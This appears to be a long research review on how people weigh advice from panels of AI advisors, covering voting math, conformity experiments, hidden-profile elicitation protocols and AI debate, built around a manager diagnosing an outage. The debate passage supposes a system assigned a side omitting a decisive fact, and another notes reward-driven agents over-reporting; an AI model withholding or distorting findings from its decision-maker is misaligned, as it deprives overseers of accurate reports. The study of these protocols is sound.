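Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, a dataset in which paid online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker gave an answer, saw a response from either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, and could then change the answer. Both AI models are old by late-2026 standards. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers in which the AI recommended a definite option.

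AI assistance raised workers' accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%, but they gave the AI's information about a quarter of the weight a rational person would have (a trust of 0.285). Workers using GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. Workers using Llama were right 79.5% of the time, about the same as Llama alone (78.7%).

The estimated overlap was low, at 0.071 for GPT-4o and 0.127 for Llama. It was about 0.20 in mathematics and close to zero in moral reasoning. At the workers' level of trust, the formula gives a danger point of about 0.86, far above these estimates. The data rule out the possibility that people ignored the overlap completely, but there was too little overlap to show how much of it they noticed. ChatBench is therefore good evidence that people can give an AI too little weight, but poor evidence about double counting. The manager's situation is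 quite different because three of the four facts behind each system's answer are on a ticket she has read herself.

Raising trust would not have helped everyone. Kong and colleagues simulated workers who, whenever they disagreed with the AI, chose the answer more likely to be right given their own confidence and the AI's record on that question. This raised accuracy with GPT-4o by 2.6 points but lowered it with Llama by 1.4. The real workers could read Llama's reasoning and sometimes see that it was wrong, which the simulation did not account for.

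### From one AI advisor to several

Everything the two papers prove concerns one person and one AI. With a panel, each advisor's evidence can overlap with the person's and with every other advisor's. If the manager forms her own view from the ticket and then adds the four systems' log-odds, she gets 3 + 8 = +11, which counts each of the three ticket facts five times and each of the four unique facts once.

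The algebra for estimates extends to this case if one assumes that a person who ignores overlap with one AI also ignores it with four. Take a prior, a person and four advisors, all with a precision of 1, and let every pair among the person and the advisors have an error correlation of r. T is then 6. There are ten such pairs, and each adds 2r/36 to the loss:

expected loss = 1/6 + 20r/36

With a correlation of 0.75, the loss is 0.58, compared with 0.50 for a person who has one such advisor or none. Advice stops helping at a correlation of 0.75 with one advisor and 0.60 with four. Errors that advisors share because of similar training count toward r in the same way as shared facts. Amin and colleagues don't make this calculation, and its main assumption is open to doubt. People might give each of four advisors even less weight than the ChatBench workers gave one, which would offset some of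 the double counting. Or they might trust four advisors more because the advisors agree.

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how far agreement deserves that trust. If K independent advisors are each right with probability p, a unanimous answer to a yes-or-no question is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^K)

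If four advisors are each right 70% of the time, make independent errors, and all give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, that answer has a 97% chance of being right. If the four always gave the same answer, the chance would be 70%. In simulations with correlated errors, Sasahara and colleagues found that panels were unanimously wrong more often than they would be with independent errors. They suggest that people who assume independence will trust such panels too much, but the study simulated only the advisors' votes and did not measure how people respond to them.

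## How people respond to agreement and disagreement among AI advisors

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba tested how people respond to the votes of an AI panel. They gave AI advice to 348 workers from a Japanese crowdsourcing site and compared each person's answers before and after reading it.

### One, three or five advisors

Each participant predicted one of three things: whether an American in the mid-1990s earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. For each of 50 short profiles, participants made a prediction, read the advisors' predictions and reasons one at a time, and then made a final prediction.

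The advisors were decision trees, simple programs that reach a prediction through a chain of questions about the profile. OpenAI's GPT-4o put the reasons for their predictions into sentences. Each tree was right on 35 of the 50 profiles, or 70%. Participants were right 64% of the time before they saw any advice.

People did better with three advisors than with one on two of the tasks. Average accuracy on the income task was 73.7% with three advisors and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy on the dating task was 68% with three and 64% with one. Panel size made no significant difference to predictions of reoffending. Five advisors were not significantly better than one on any task, though the difference on the dating task was close to significant. With only 26 to 32 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit, so it doesn't establish that five advisors are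 worse than three.

Another 88 participants saw three advisors with faces, names and a conversational tone. These additions didn't significantly change accuracy or how often people followed the panel.

### Unanimous and divided panels

People's responses depended heavily on how the three advisors voted. The table covers cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the majority's answer.

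| Task | Kept a correct answer when all three advisors were wrong | Kept a correct answer when two of three were wrong | Switched when all three were right | Switched when two of three were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

Each question had only two possible answers, so the dissenting advisor in these cases always agreed with the participant. That support made participants much more likely to keep their first answer, whether it was right or wrong. A unanimous vote also raised confidence, while a divided one lowered it.

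Tsuchiya and Baba used the trees' predictions for each profile as the votes instead of assigning the votes themselves. Unanimous panels were also more accurate than divided ones. Some of the difference in the table may therefore come from the profiles themselves.

With five advisors, a single dissent again weakened the majority's influence. On the reoffending task, people who initially disagreed with the majority switched to its answer 67% of the time after a unanimous vote and 38% after a 4–1 vote. On the dating task, the figures were 65% and 42%. On the income task, they were 88% and 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

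The dissent also kept people from following good advice. On the reoffending task, people whose first prediction differed from the majority's ended up right 67% of the time after a unanimous vote but only 37% of the time after a 4–1 vote. Even so, across all 4–1 votes, people's final predictions were more accurate than their first ones on all three tasks.

A 3–2 vote did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, and it lowered confidence on the income and reoffending tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion from too many conflicting opinions.

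### Pressure or evidence

People may follow a majority because they take it as evidence (*informational conformity*) or because they feel pressure to go along (*normative conformity*). Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that both contributed.

There is little evidence that pressure led participants to switch. Participants rated how much pressure they felt on a scale from 0 to 6, and the average was 1.6 or lower in every group. People who felt more pressure switched significantly more often in only two of the nine groups with several advisors. Some participants wrote that they felt they had to go along with the majority, but others wrote that a repeated view seemed more likely to be correct.

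People may respond differently when a question has no correct answer. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), 94 people discussed two social issues with one, three or five AI agents. Several agents were more likely than one to influence people's opinions, but with five agents, more participants rejected the arguments and moved further from the agents' position. The manager's question about the cause of an outage does have a correct answer, so it is closer to the prediction tasks.

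### Why larger panels look more divided

A good panel will often disagree, and Sasahara and colleagues calculate how often. They assume that K advisors answer a yes-or-no question independently and that each is right with probability p, which is more than one half. They count a vote as a *visible split* if at least two advisors are on each side, because a lone dissent could be one advisor's mistake. With q = 1 − p, and at least four advisors, the probability is

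P(visible split) = 1 − p^(K−1) × (Kq + p) − q^(K−1) × (Kp + q)

The first subtracted term is the chance that at most one advisor is wrong, and the second is the chance that at most one is right. The table shows results for advisors that are each right 70% of the time, where a coin toss settles any tie.

| Advisors | The majority is right | The panel visibly splits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 26% |
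| 6 | 84% | 57% |
| 10 | 90% | 85% |
| 14 | 94% | 95% |
| 20 | 97% | 99% |

The probability of a visible split and the probability of a correct majority both approach 100% as the panel grows. A split becomes more likely than a correct majority at 14 advisors, or at 6 if each is right 60% of the time and 32 if each is right 75% of the time. The two events mostly occur together, so the majority is still usually right. With 14 advisors, the panel splits and the majority is right 89% of the time.

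In a large panel of advisors that are each correct with probability p and wrong with probability q, each additional advisor multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by roughly √(4pq) and the chance of a nearly unanimous vote by roughly p. For advisors that are 70% accurate, these factors are 0.92 and 0.70, so near-unanimity disappears faster than wrong majorities do. The factors are equal at 80% accuracy, and above that level wrong majorities disappear faster. Splits are still common there. Twenty advisors that are each 90% accurate have a correct majority more than 99.999% of the time, yet they visibly split on 61% of questions.

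Once someone has seen the vote, the formula for a unanimous panel also works for a divided one, with the margin d (the number of votes by which the majority wins) in place of the number of advisors:

P(the majority is right) = 1 / (1 + (q/p)^d)

If 14 advisors are each 70% accurate, their majority has a 94% chance of being right before the vote is known. An 8–6 vote lowers that chance to 84.5%, and a 10–4 vote raises it to 99.4%. Opposing votes cancel, so an 8–6 vote is only as informative as agreement between two advisors.

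A person is therefore right to become less confident after an 8–6 vote. Rejecting the majority would still be a mistake unless the person had independent evidence strong enough to outweigh the 84.5% chance that the majority is correct.

In simulations by Sasahara and colleagues, correlated errors make visible disagreement less common and unanimous mistakes much more common. When 14 advisors are each 70% accurate and have an underlying correlation of 0.5, the panel visibly splits on 63% of questions, compared with 95% if the advisors were independent. All 14 are wrong on about one question in 66, compared with one in 20 million.

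The advisors' average accuracy can also be misleading. If each advisor is right 51% of the time on half of the questions and 89% on the other half, their average is 70%. But a majority of 14 is right only 76% of the time, because it is little better than chance on the hard questions.

### Warranted doubt and confusion

The margin formula gives a rough standard for judging how people responded in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment. The last three columns of the table show how often people who first disagreed with the majority, or with their only advisor, switched to its answer.

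| Vote | Margin | Chance the majority is right, if advisors are independent | Switched, income | Switched, reoffending | Switched, dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One advisor | 1 | 70% | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| 2–1 | 1 | 70% | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 3–2 | 1 | 70% | 30% | 21% | 28% |
| 3–0 | 3 | 93% | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 4–1 | 3 | 93% | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 5–0 | 5 | 99% | 88% | 67% | 65% |

Unanimous panels, which had the widest margins for their size, persuaded people most often. But at the same margin, people switched less often when more advisors dissented. By the formula, a 3–2 vote deserves as much trust as a single advisor, yet on the income task people switched 30% of the time after a 3–2 vote and 54% of the time after one advisor. Seeing advisors disagree may have led people to trust the majority less than they should have.

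Harder cases could also explain this pattern. Advisors tend to disagree on difficult profiles, where each is right less often than its 70% average, so a 3–2 majority may be less reliable than the formula implies. The trees were also trained on the same 500 examples, so their votes were not independent.

Even if the formula's figures were correct, ignoring a 3–2 majority would do little harm. Someone who is right 64% of the time has odds of about 1.8 to 1 for their own answer, while the majority's vote gives odds of 2.3 to 1 for the other. If the two judgments were independent, switching to the majority's answer would be right 57% of the time. After a 4–1 vote, switching would be right 88% of the time, so keeping one's own answer would be a much worse mistake.

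Participants' ratings don't clearly show confusion either. How confusing they rated the advice did not differ significantly between panel sizes, although they were rating the whole session, not just the 3–2 votes. Much of their hesitation after a 3–2 vote may therefore have been warranted.

### When agreement is not a sign of accuracy

Unanimous panels in that experiment were more likely to be right, so people had some reason to trust them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) removed this connection between agreement and accuracy. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 assessed each car from its photographs alone, from its specifications alone, and from both together.

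Every participant saw the overall verdict, and half also saw the two partial assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the partial assessments agreed.

People still treated agreement as a sign of accuracy. When the partial assessments agreed, showing them raised the share of correct verdicts that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0% and lowered the share of wrong verdicts they rejected from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the partial assessments disagreed, showing them had almost no effect.

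Participants never learned which verdicts were right, so they couldn't discover that agreement was uninformative. Agreement is usually a good sign outside the experiment, so following it may have been a sensible habit. Only eight of the cars with matching assessments had a wrong verdict, so the evidence about wrong verdicts is also limited.

A coordinating AI could put the manager in a similar position by recommending the rollback and adding that the network and hardware systems agree. If she responded as these participants did, she would be less likely to catch an error after hearing that the systems agree, and no more careful after hearing that they disagree.

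### Second opinions

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports experiments in which people reacted more strongly to disagreement than to agreement. Participants judged whether movie reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 15 of 20 reviews. Some also saw a second opinion on each review. They followed the AI less when the second opinion contradicted it, whether the AI was right or wrong, but did not follow it more when the second opinion agreed.

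These results may differ from those for used cars because the overall verdict on each car already accounted for both assessments, so a conflict between them could look settled. Nobody had settled the conflict between the AI and the second opinion.

The second opinions did not improve accuracy. In the group whose second opinions agreed with the AI most often, people followed the AI's wrong answers about 12 percentage points less often but rejected its correct answers about 6 points more often. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the 6-point change affected more reviews. In another experiment, telling people that the second opinion came from a different AI instead of a person made little difference. The opinions in both groups actually came from people.

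*Dissenting Explanations* (2023) gave people an argument against an AI's prediction, instead of a second verdict, as they tried to spot deceptive reviews. People relied less on wrong predictions when they read the opposing argument, but the study covered only this task.

Second opinions may work better when people ask for them. Lu and colleagues let some participants request one on any review, and a little over a third did so at least once. In the group whose second opinions usually agreed with the AI, 31 people requested at least one. These 31 followed the AI's wrong answers 47% of the time, compared with 61% among similar people who couldn't request a second opinion, and they did not reject significantly more correct answers. The result is only suggestive because the group was small and its members chose to ask.

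In interviews for *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, a few highly experienced clinicians said they consulted AI when they were still unsure after making their own judgment. They disagreed about whether its opinion was like that of an expert, a peer or a less experienced colleague.

Waiting to consult an AI could lead to worse decisions. In a randomized trial, *From Tool to Teammate* compared clinicians who used AI as a first opinion with others who used it as a second opinion. The AI-first group scored 85% overall and the AI-second group scored 82%, while clinicians without AI scored 75%. The difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant, but the AI-first group did about 9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The trial used one AI, so it doesn't show in what order to consult a panel.

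People can also take one advisor's agreement as a reason to keep a wrong answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players competing in teams that each had two AI teammates. On some questions, a team gave its own answer, saw both AIs' answers and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

Teams switched answers 82% of the time when both AIs gave the same correct answer, but 45% of the time when the AIs disagreed, even if one AI was right. When one AI made the same mistake as the team and the other AI was correct, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but a majority vote would also have favored the wrong answer, since the team and one AI outnumbered the other AI.

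When the AIs disagreed, teams got better with practice at picking the right one, and their success rate rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament. Unlike the people judging used cars, they had been able to watch the AIs succeed and fail. But the study was observational, and the players could discuss their decisions, so the results may not hold for one person deciding alone.

### Dissent from an advisor with different evidence

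In the prediction tasks, the movie reviews and the trivia games, all the advisors judged the same case from the same material, which participants could also see. The two assessments of each car used different material, but participants could see all of it. These experiments therefore test how people respond to a majority, not whether they discover a fact that only one advisor has.

When similar advisors have the same material, the one that disagrees has probably made a mistake, but on the manager's panel it may be the only one with the decisive fact. Suppose the sensors show that the storage unit is failing, not just running hot, which changes the log-odds for the rollback by −4 instead of −1. The hardware system's total is then 3 − 4 = −1, so it recommends taking out the storage unit. The other three systems are still at +2 and recommend the rollback.

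If the manager treats the systems as independent advisors that are each right 70% of the time, a 3–1 vote means there is an 84.5% chance that the rollback is right. But the seven facts add up to 3 − 3 − 4 = −4, which means the chance is only 2%. She can't tell from the vote alone whether the hardware system has made an error or found something important, so she has to ask what it found.

In the original example, where all four systems recommend the rollback, she wouldn't even have this warning.

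## Ways of asking that bring out unique information

In an elicitation protocol, the manager asks every advisor the same questions whether or not their recommendations differ, so she doesn't need a warning to find facts that only one advisor has. Researchers have compared many such protocols, but mostly with AI agents that discuss a problem and then vote, with no person making the decision.

### Warnings and requests to share

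The simplest protocol is to add a sentence to the instructions. Li and colleagues tested several such sentences with GPT-4.1 on three HiddenBench tasks, in which four agents could read everything the others wrote. Telling the agents to be cooperative or constructive, or to reason step by step, left accuracy at 20% to 24%, compared with 23.3% without any addition. Warning them that members had different information raised accuracy to 36.7%, and asking them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Even that request closed a little less than half of the gap between the accuracy without any addition and the accuracy with full information.

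A similar warning did not help people. *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2006) reviews earlier experiments in which groups favored shared information just as strongly after hearing that their members had different information. Groups favored it less when members learned where to look for unique information. But Greitemeyer and colleagues doubted this would help much in practice, because hardly anyone knows before a discussion which facts are shared.

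The manager is better placed than most groups because she has the ticket herself and knows what data each system reads. In one paragraph, she can tell all four systems that everyone has the ticket, that one of them reads the network logs, another the sensors, and so on. Each system then knows which findings only it can supply. Chu and Shen's error-code experiment gives some reason to expect a benefit, since an agent chose better entries from its manual once it knew which code mattered. No one seems to have tested this step with AI advisors that report to a person.

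### Forced disclosure and a two-stage exchange

Li and colleagues tested three stronger protocols on 18 tasks. They also used two of them, forced disclosure of every fact and a secretary that summarizes each round, to diagnose why ordinary discussion fails.

The third, a *two-stage exchange*, lets the agents choose which facts to share. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two facts that matter for the decision and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then summarizes the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes. The agents aren't told that they have different information.

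| Protocol | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% | 4.3% |
| Secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% | not tested |
| Two-stage exchange | 80.0% | 72.7% | 74.3% |
| Forced disclosure | 92.6% | 98.2% | not tested |

These scores are not comparable with those for the extra sentences, because GPT-4.1 started from 3.7% on these tasks and 23.3% on the other three. The 18 tasks also seem unusually hard to solve by ordinary discussion. GPT-4.1 averaged 32.1% on the benchmark's 58 four-agent tasks, so the two-stage exchange might raise scores less on a typical task.

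In the outage example, asking for a reason against the leading option would work very well. The rollback leads, and the only evidence any system has against it is its own unique finding, so a system that answered honestly would have to report what the manager needs. The limit of one or two facts wouldn't be a problem, because each system has only four.

But HiddenBench contains only tasks in which the shared facts mislead, so these results don't show what happens when the leading option is right. Four advisors who must each object to a correct answer could produce four weak objections, which a manager might mistake for a serious case against it. Li and colleagues also tested the exchange as a whole, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the objections and how much from the request for facts.

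### Facts without arguments

Advisors can send facts, arguments or both. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on HiddenBench with four copies of Qwen3.8-27B. It measured the amount of text each option generated as a multiple of what one agent generates working alone.

| Protocol | What agents exchange | Accuracy | Cost in single agents |
|---|---|---|---|
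| Blackboard | Messages on a common board | 36.9% | 8.6 |
| Debate, two rounds | Answers and reasons | 68.8% | 8.8 |
| Debate, three rounds, with a warning that facts are split | Answers and reasons | 84.1% | 11.1 |
| Shared context | Every agent's facts, attached to the common record | 88.1% | 7.9 |
| Fact forwarding | Only the agent's own private facts | 95.9% | 6.2 |
| Shared context and fact forwarding | Both | 97.2% | 6.0 |

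Fact forwarding was more accurate than either debate and cost less. It even did slightly better than the 94.2% reached by an agent with all the facts and the same budget. In the debates, agents drew conclusions from partial facts, and their readers adopted these conclusions in place of the facts they lacked. Under shared context, agents attached comments to the facts, and in one case shown by He and colleagues, an argument misled even an agent that had every fact.

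They also checked whether picking the best answer from separate agents could have done as well. With the same budget as fact forwarding, the chance that at least one agent would be right was about 65%, so no way of choosing among their answers could have reached 95.9%. With the same budget as the two-round debate, the chance was about 70%, slightly above what the debate achieved.

Discussion was less useful when every agent had the same material. On six such benchmarks, three established discussion methods never beat a simple majority vote with the same budget. A manager who has her systems confer therefore benefits mainly from the facts they share with each other, and she can ask for those facts directly.

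Fact forwarding had an advantage that real panels lack, because the experimenters knew which facts were private and the protocol could restrict each agent to forwarding those. An advisor that reads real records has to work out which of its findings the others don't have, and it may guess wrong.

### Separate lists, sources and wording

One way to apply these results is to ask for facts before opinions. The manager asks each system to list the findings that bear on the outage but aren't on the ticket, and to name the log entry, sensor or message behind each one. She asks for recommendations only after all four lists have arrived. While writing its list, each system has access only to its own data and the ticket.

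Separate lists avoid the losses that *The Deliberative Illusion* found once agents began to discuss their evidence. But asking for facts first may not be enough. Greitemeyer and colleagues report that telling human groups to collect all the information before stating preferences did not reduce their focus on shared facts. People can form a preference without stating it, and an AI advisor can also settle on an answer before it chooses which facts to list. Asking the advisor for the strongest finding against its own answer would address this more directly.

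Naming sources helps the manager notice when two statements come from the same document. It may not stop her from counting them twice, since readers in Yousif and colleagues' experiments could usually name the repeated expert and were still swayed. Listing each document once, with every statement drawn from it, would leave less for her to notice. The list should probably not show how many systems mentioned each fact. Such labels misled DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Imel and colleagues' hidden-profile tests, although they helped another model when the widely known facts were right.

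The wording of the request also affects which information an advisor offers. An advisor asked "What could explain the failed payments?" can suggest the storage unit, which is harder to bring up in reply to "Should we roll back the release?" because that question names only one option. Asking the open question first takes one more message per advisor.

If the manager can't avoid naming an option, she can vary which one she names. Suppose naming an option moves a system's log-odds by 1 toward it. If she names the rollback in all four requests, the average also moves by 1. If she names the rollback in two and the storage unit in the other two, the shifts cancel in the average. Each answer is still distorted, though, and the systems will seem to disagree more than they do. She could also put both versions to the same system in separate sessions. If it recommends whichever option she names, its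 recommendation depends on her wording.

Varying the wording of a request would not remove errors that have other causes. Kohli's nine models stayed about as correlated when he rephrased a neutral request. Nobody appears to have tested whether neutral or varied requests help a person who consults a panel of AI advisors make better decisions.

### Choosing the next question

The protocols so far fix every question in advance. Consilience, the controller that Babu and colleagues developed, chooses each question during the discussion. After every message, each agent gives a probability for each option, and the program updates six measures of the discussion:

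- uncertainty, which is high when the agents' average probabilities are spread evenly over the options
- disagreement, or how far the individual agents are from that average
- redundancy, or how much the latest message repeats earlier ones
- evidence gain, or how much new and relevant information the latest message adds
- cost, measured by the length of the transcript
- premature consensus, which is high when the agents are confident early on without much new evidence

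With p as the average probability of the leading option and g as the evidence gain on a scale from 0 to 1, premature consensus is

p × (1 − g)

and it counts only in the early rounds, when p is above 0.70 and g is below 0.30. If the manager's four systems stood at 88% for the rollback and the latest message only repeated the ticket, it would be 0.88.

The program then chooses one of four requests and an agent to answer it. In the simplest version, fixed rules make the choice.

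| State of the discussion | Request | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Confident, with little recent evidence | Challenge: test the leading option and give any evidence against it | The agent furthest from the average |
| Strong disagreement | Clarify: explain the evidence behind a different view | The agent furthest from the average |
| Repetitive or uninformative messages | Seek evidence: give one new fact that supports or rules out an option | The agent that has spoken least |
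| None of these | Route: give a concise fact that supports or rules out an option | The agent that has spoken least |

The reason for the last column is that an agent with an unusual view may have evidence the others lack, and a quiet agent may still have facts to share.

Across 12 models, the rule-based version was right on an average of 83% of HiddenBench tasks, compared with 26% for agents that simply took turns and 70% for agents with all the facts. Versions in which a language model or a small neural network chose the requests averaged between 77% and 80%.

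The controller may not account for all of this gain. Consilience's instructions to each agent list separately the facts that only that agent can see, and ask it to share evidence that would help the group. HiddenBench's standard instructions do neither. If the turn-taking agents had the standard instructions, some of the improvement came from labeling the facts that only one agent could see.

Babu and colleagues also removed one request at a time. With all four requests, the different versions averaged 88.1%. Without "route" the average fell to 83.5%, and without "seek evidence" to 84.2%. Both of these requests simply ask a quiet agent for a fact. Removing "challenge" lowered the average by only about one point, and removing "clarify" made no difference. One task is worth 1.5 points in this test, so the smaller effects could be chance.

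The choice of speaker had a less clear effect. Matching the speaker to the request improved the discussion slightly more than taking turns did on one measure and slightly less on another. Always asking the agent that disagreed most, or the one that had spoken most, worked worse than both of these methods.

#### What the guarantee covers

Consilience also offers a statistical guarantee about its choice of request. Before choosing, the program tries all four requests from the same point in the discussion and scores the results with a weighted combination of the six measures. A request's *regret* is how much worse it scores than the best of the four. Using earlier discussions, the program sets a limit for each round that the regret of the controller's choice should stay within with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If the regret exceeds the limit, the program uses the best request instead.

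Babu and colleagues note that this guarantee doesn't ensure that the final answer is right, or that a better score makes a right answer more likely. They also say it applies to only one round at a time. If ten rounds each had an independent 90% chance of staying within the limit, the chance that all ten would do so is only 35%. The guarantee also requires new discussions to be statistically like those used to set the limits, and discussions might not be if the panel has new data or a new model.

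The guarantee also requires a lot of computation. Each trial needs a message and then new probabilities from every agent, so a panel of four must produce at least 20 responses per round to add one message to the discussion. The rule-based version averaged about 82% on the same 12 models without these trials, so the trials seem to contribute little to accuracy.

A manager could read the four reports and then ask whichever system has given her the least information for another fact. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* provides the closest evidence involving people. It tested a language model that monitored group discussions for too much information, unequal participation and early agreement, and intervened when it classified a group as needing help. Across 138 groups of three people choosing a job candidate, facilitation raised the rate of correct consensus from 32.6% to 56.5%. However,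 the experiment tested an AI drawing facts out of people, whereas the manager needs to draw facts out of AI systems.

### Dissent and debate

Disagreement can bring out facts because advisors have to defend their views. Greitemeyer and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which groups revealed more information and solved hidden profiles more often when members started with different preferences. Disagreement helped even when nobody had preferred the right option at the start.

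Assigning people to disagree has worked less well. In one experiment, 28 groups of three students chose among apartments, business premises or job candidates. Half of the groups used an advocacy procedure, in which each member argued for each of the three options in turn, for three minutes at a time. These groups mentioned 44% of their unique information, compared with 38% in ordinary discussions, but they didn't make significantly better decisions. On the hidden profiles, only 7% of all decisions were correct, and no group chose the correct option unless at least one member had preferred it at the start.

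The members' first preferences explain most of this. In 91% of the hidden-profile cases with a clear majority, the group chose what most members had wanted before they talked, and the amount of unique information they discussed did not predict how well they decided. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch therefore treat how people process information as a separate problem from how they discuss it. A manager who has settled on the rollback after reading the ticket could receive all four unique findings and still discount them.

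Experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Quality of group decisions by board members* (Coffeng, van Steenbergen and colleagues, 2021) tested 47 groups of board members from Dutch nonprofit organizations on a hidden profile, and about a fifth chose the best candidate. Some groups used an advocacy procedure and others listed pros and cons on a sheet, but neither method improved decisions. Participants who used them still felt they had weighed the pros and cons more adequately, so a procedure can raise people's opinion of a decision without improving it.

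Some procedures have worked better. In *Development and testing of an intervention to improve group decision-making effectiveness*, Donovan combined techniques from earlier research and tested them with groups of four students running a fictional film studio. Groups that received the intervention shared more unique information and made significantly better decisions than groups without it.

#### An AI agent told to dissent

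With AI agents, the effect of an assigned dissenter depends on the model. Li and colleagues instructed one agent in a group of four to take an adversarial stance. Accuracy rose from 23% to 49% for GPT-4.1 and from 0% to 28% for GPT-5-Mini, barely changed for GPT-4.1-Mini, and fell from 89% to 31% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Adding more dissenters helped some models and hurt others, including GPT-4.1, which dropped to 34% with two.

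Li and colleagues suggest that a dissenter can interrupt a premature agreement but can also disrupt a group that already shares its facts well. A manager would have to test her own systems to learn which happens. The two-stage exchange looks safer because every agent is asked for an objection and none is assigned to oppose the others. It improved results for both Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4.1, although on different tasks.

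#### Debate before a human judge

In an AI debate, two systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement about little-known science or technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

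Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among participants who read debates. Among those who instead questioned a single AI consultant that argued for one of the two statements, it went from about 51% to 49%. Because the debate readers started about 10 points lower, the final difference of 9 points is a fairer measure of the benefit than their 16-point gain.

An earlier experiment, in which starting accuracies were more similar, supports the result. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy fell slightly with a single consultant, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

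A coordinating AI may not benefit in the same way. When Carro and colleagues used language models as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a decline that was not statistically significant. They also tested panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges, some with false background beliefs. After a debate, panels that had to reach a consensus were right 44% of the time, compared with 54% for panels whose members voted separately. Discussion did help panels of seven judges built from different models.

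Debate only partly suits the manager's problem. Carro and colleagues note that debate has beaten a single consultant when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but without such a text it has not consistently beaten judges who answer alone. The manager's systems do have material she hasn't read, but each has different material, so assigning them sides can keep information from her. If the hardware system has to argue for the rollback, it has a reason to leave out the storage unit's temperature, which no other system can supply.

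Greitemeyer and colleagues rotated their advocates partly for this reason. The manager could do the same by having each system argue for both options. With four systems, the manager would have eight arguments to read. Asking each system for a short list of facts instead might bring out the same findings with less effort.

### When advisors have thousands of facts

An agent in HiddenBench can disclose everything it knows in a few sentences, but a system that reads network logs may have thousands of entries that no other system has seen. If it disclosed them all, the manager would have to read the logs herself.

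She can shorten the lists by ruling out what she already has. Suppose a system has 200 findings, and 150 of them are also in documents that every system has. If it reports five at random, each unique finding has a 2.5% chance of reaching her. If she asks only for findings that aren't in the common documents, the chance rises to 10% and the report stays the same length. She still has the common documents, so she doesn't lose the evidence for the other side.

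The next problem is how sure a system should be that a finding matters before reporting it. He and colleagues derive a rule for a related case, in which agents report findings that may be false. Suppose a true finding is worth 1 and a false one costs c. An agent that gives a finding a probability q of being true gains on average if q exceeds (1 − q) × c, which means that it should report the finding when

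q > c / (1 + c)

The same arithmetic works for relevance. If reading an irrelevant finding harms the manager a twentieth as much as reading a relevant one helps, a system should report any finding with more than about a 5% chance of being relevant. If the harm and the benefit are equal, the threshold is 50%.

Rewarding advisors for how much they report would set their threshold for reporting too low. In a study by He and colleagues, small Qwen models were trained to find contradictions in a set of documents. When each agent's reward depended on its own success, the share of reported contradictions that were real fell from 33% to 12%. When each agent was penalized for its own false reports, the share rose to 58%.

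The rule also assumes that the advisor can tell which information is relevant, and in a hidden profile it often can't, as with the supply truck in the evacuation task.

A second round could help with this. Each system first sends a list of short headings, such as "storage unit temperature" or "delays on the storage link", without any recommendation. The manager then sends all the headings to every system and asks for related details. A finding that looked trivial alone may now look important, and nobody has to read the complete records. This adds a round of messages, and a fact left out of the headings can still be lost. Chu and Shen's result with the error code supports the idea, but their agents reported to another model rather than a person.

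Dividing the reading in advance also helps when the material is too large for one system. In an experiment by He and colleagues, four agents received a collection of documents that none could read in full. Agents that organized themselves opened many of the same documents and scored 20%. When three agents each read a separate part and a fourth combined their findings, they scored 93% and used slightly less text. The manager's systems already read separate streams, but a panel of general-purpose assistants with access to the same files would need someone to divide the reading.

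### Protocols that people have used

Most of these protocols have not yet been tested with a person who receives the answers and decides. The table gives the cost for a panel of four advisors, unless the protocol uses fewer.

| Protocol | What an advisor sees of the others | Cost | Who decided in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to share everything | The whole discussion | One extra sentence | AI agents |
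| Forced disclosure | All their facts | Four complete lists | AI agents |
| Two-stage exchange | Their facts and objections | Eight short messages and four summaries | AI agents |
| Consilience with its guarantee | The whole discussion | At least 20 responses per round | AI agents |
| Debate | The opponent's earlier arguments | Two debaters, up to 600 words to read | People and AI models |
| Separate lists with sources | Nothing | Four lists | Apparently untested |
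| Headings, then details | Their headings | Two rounds of short lists | Apparently untested |

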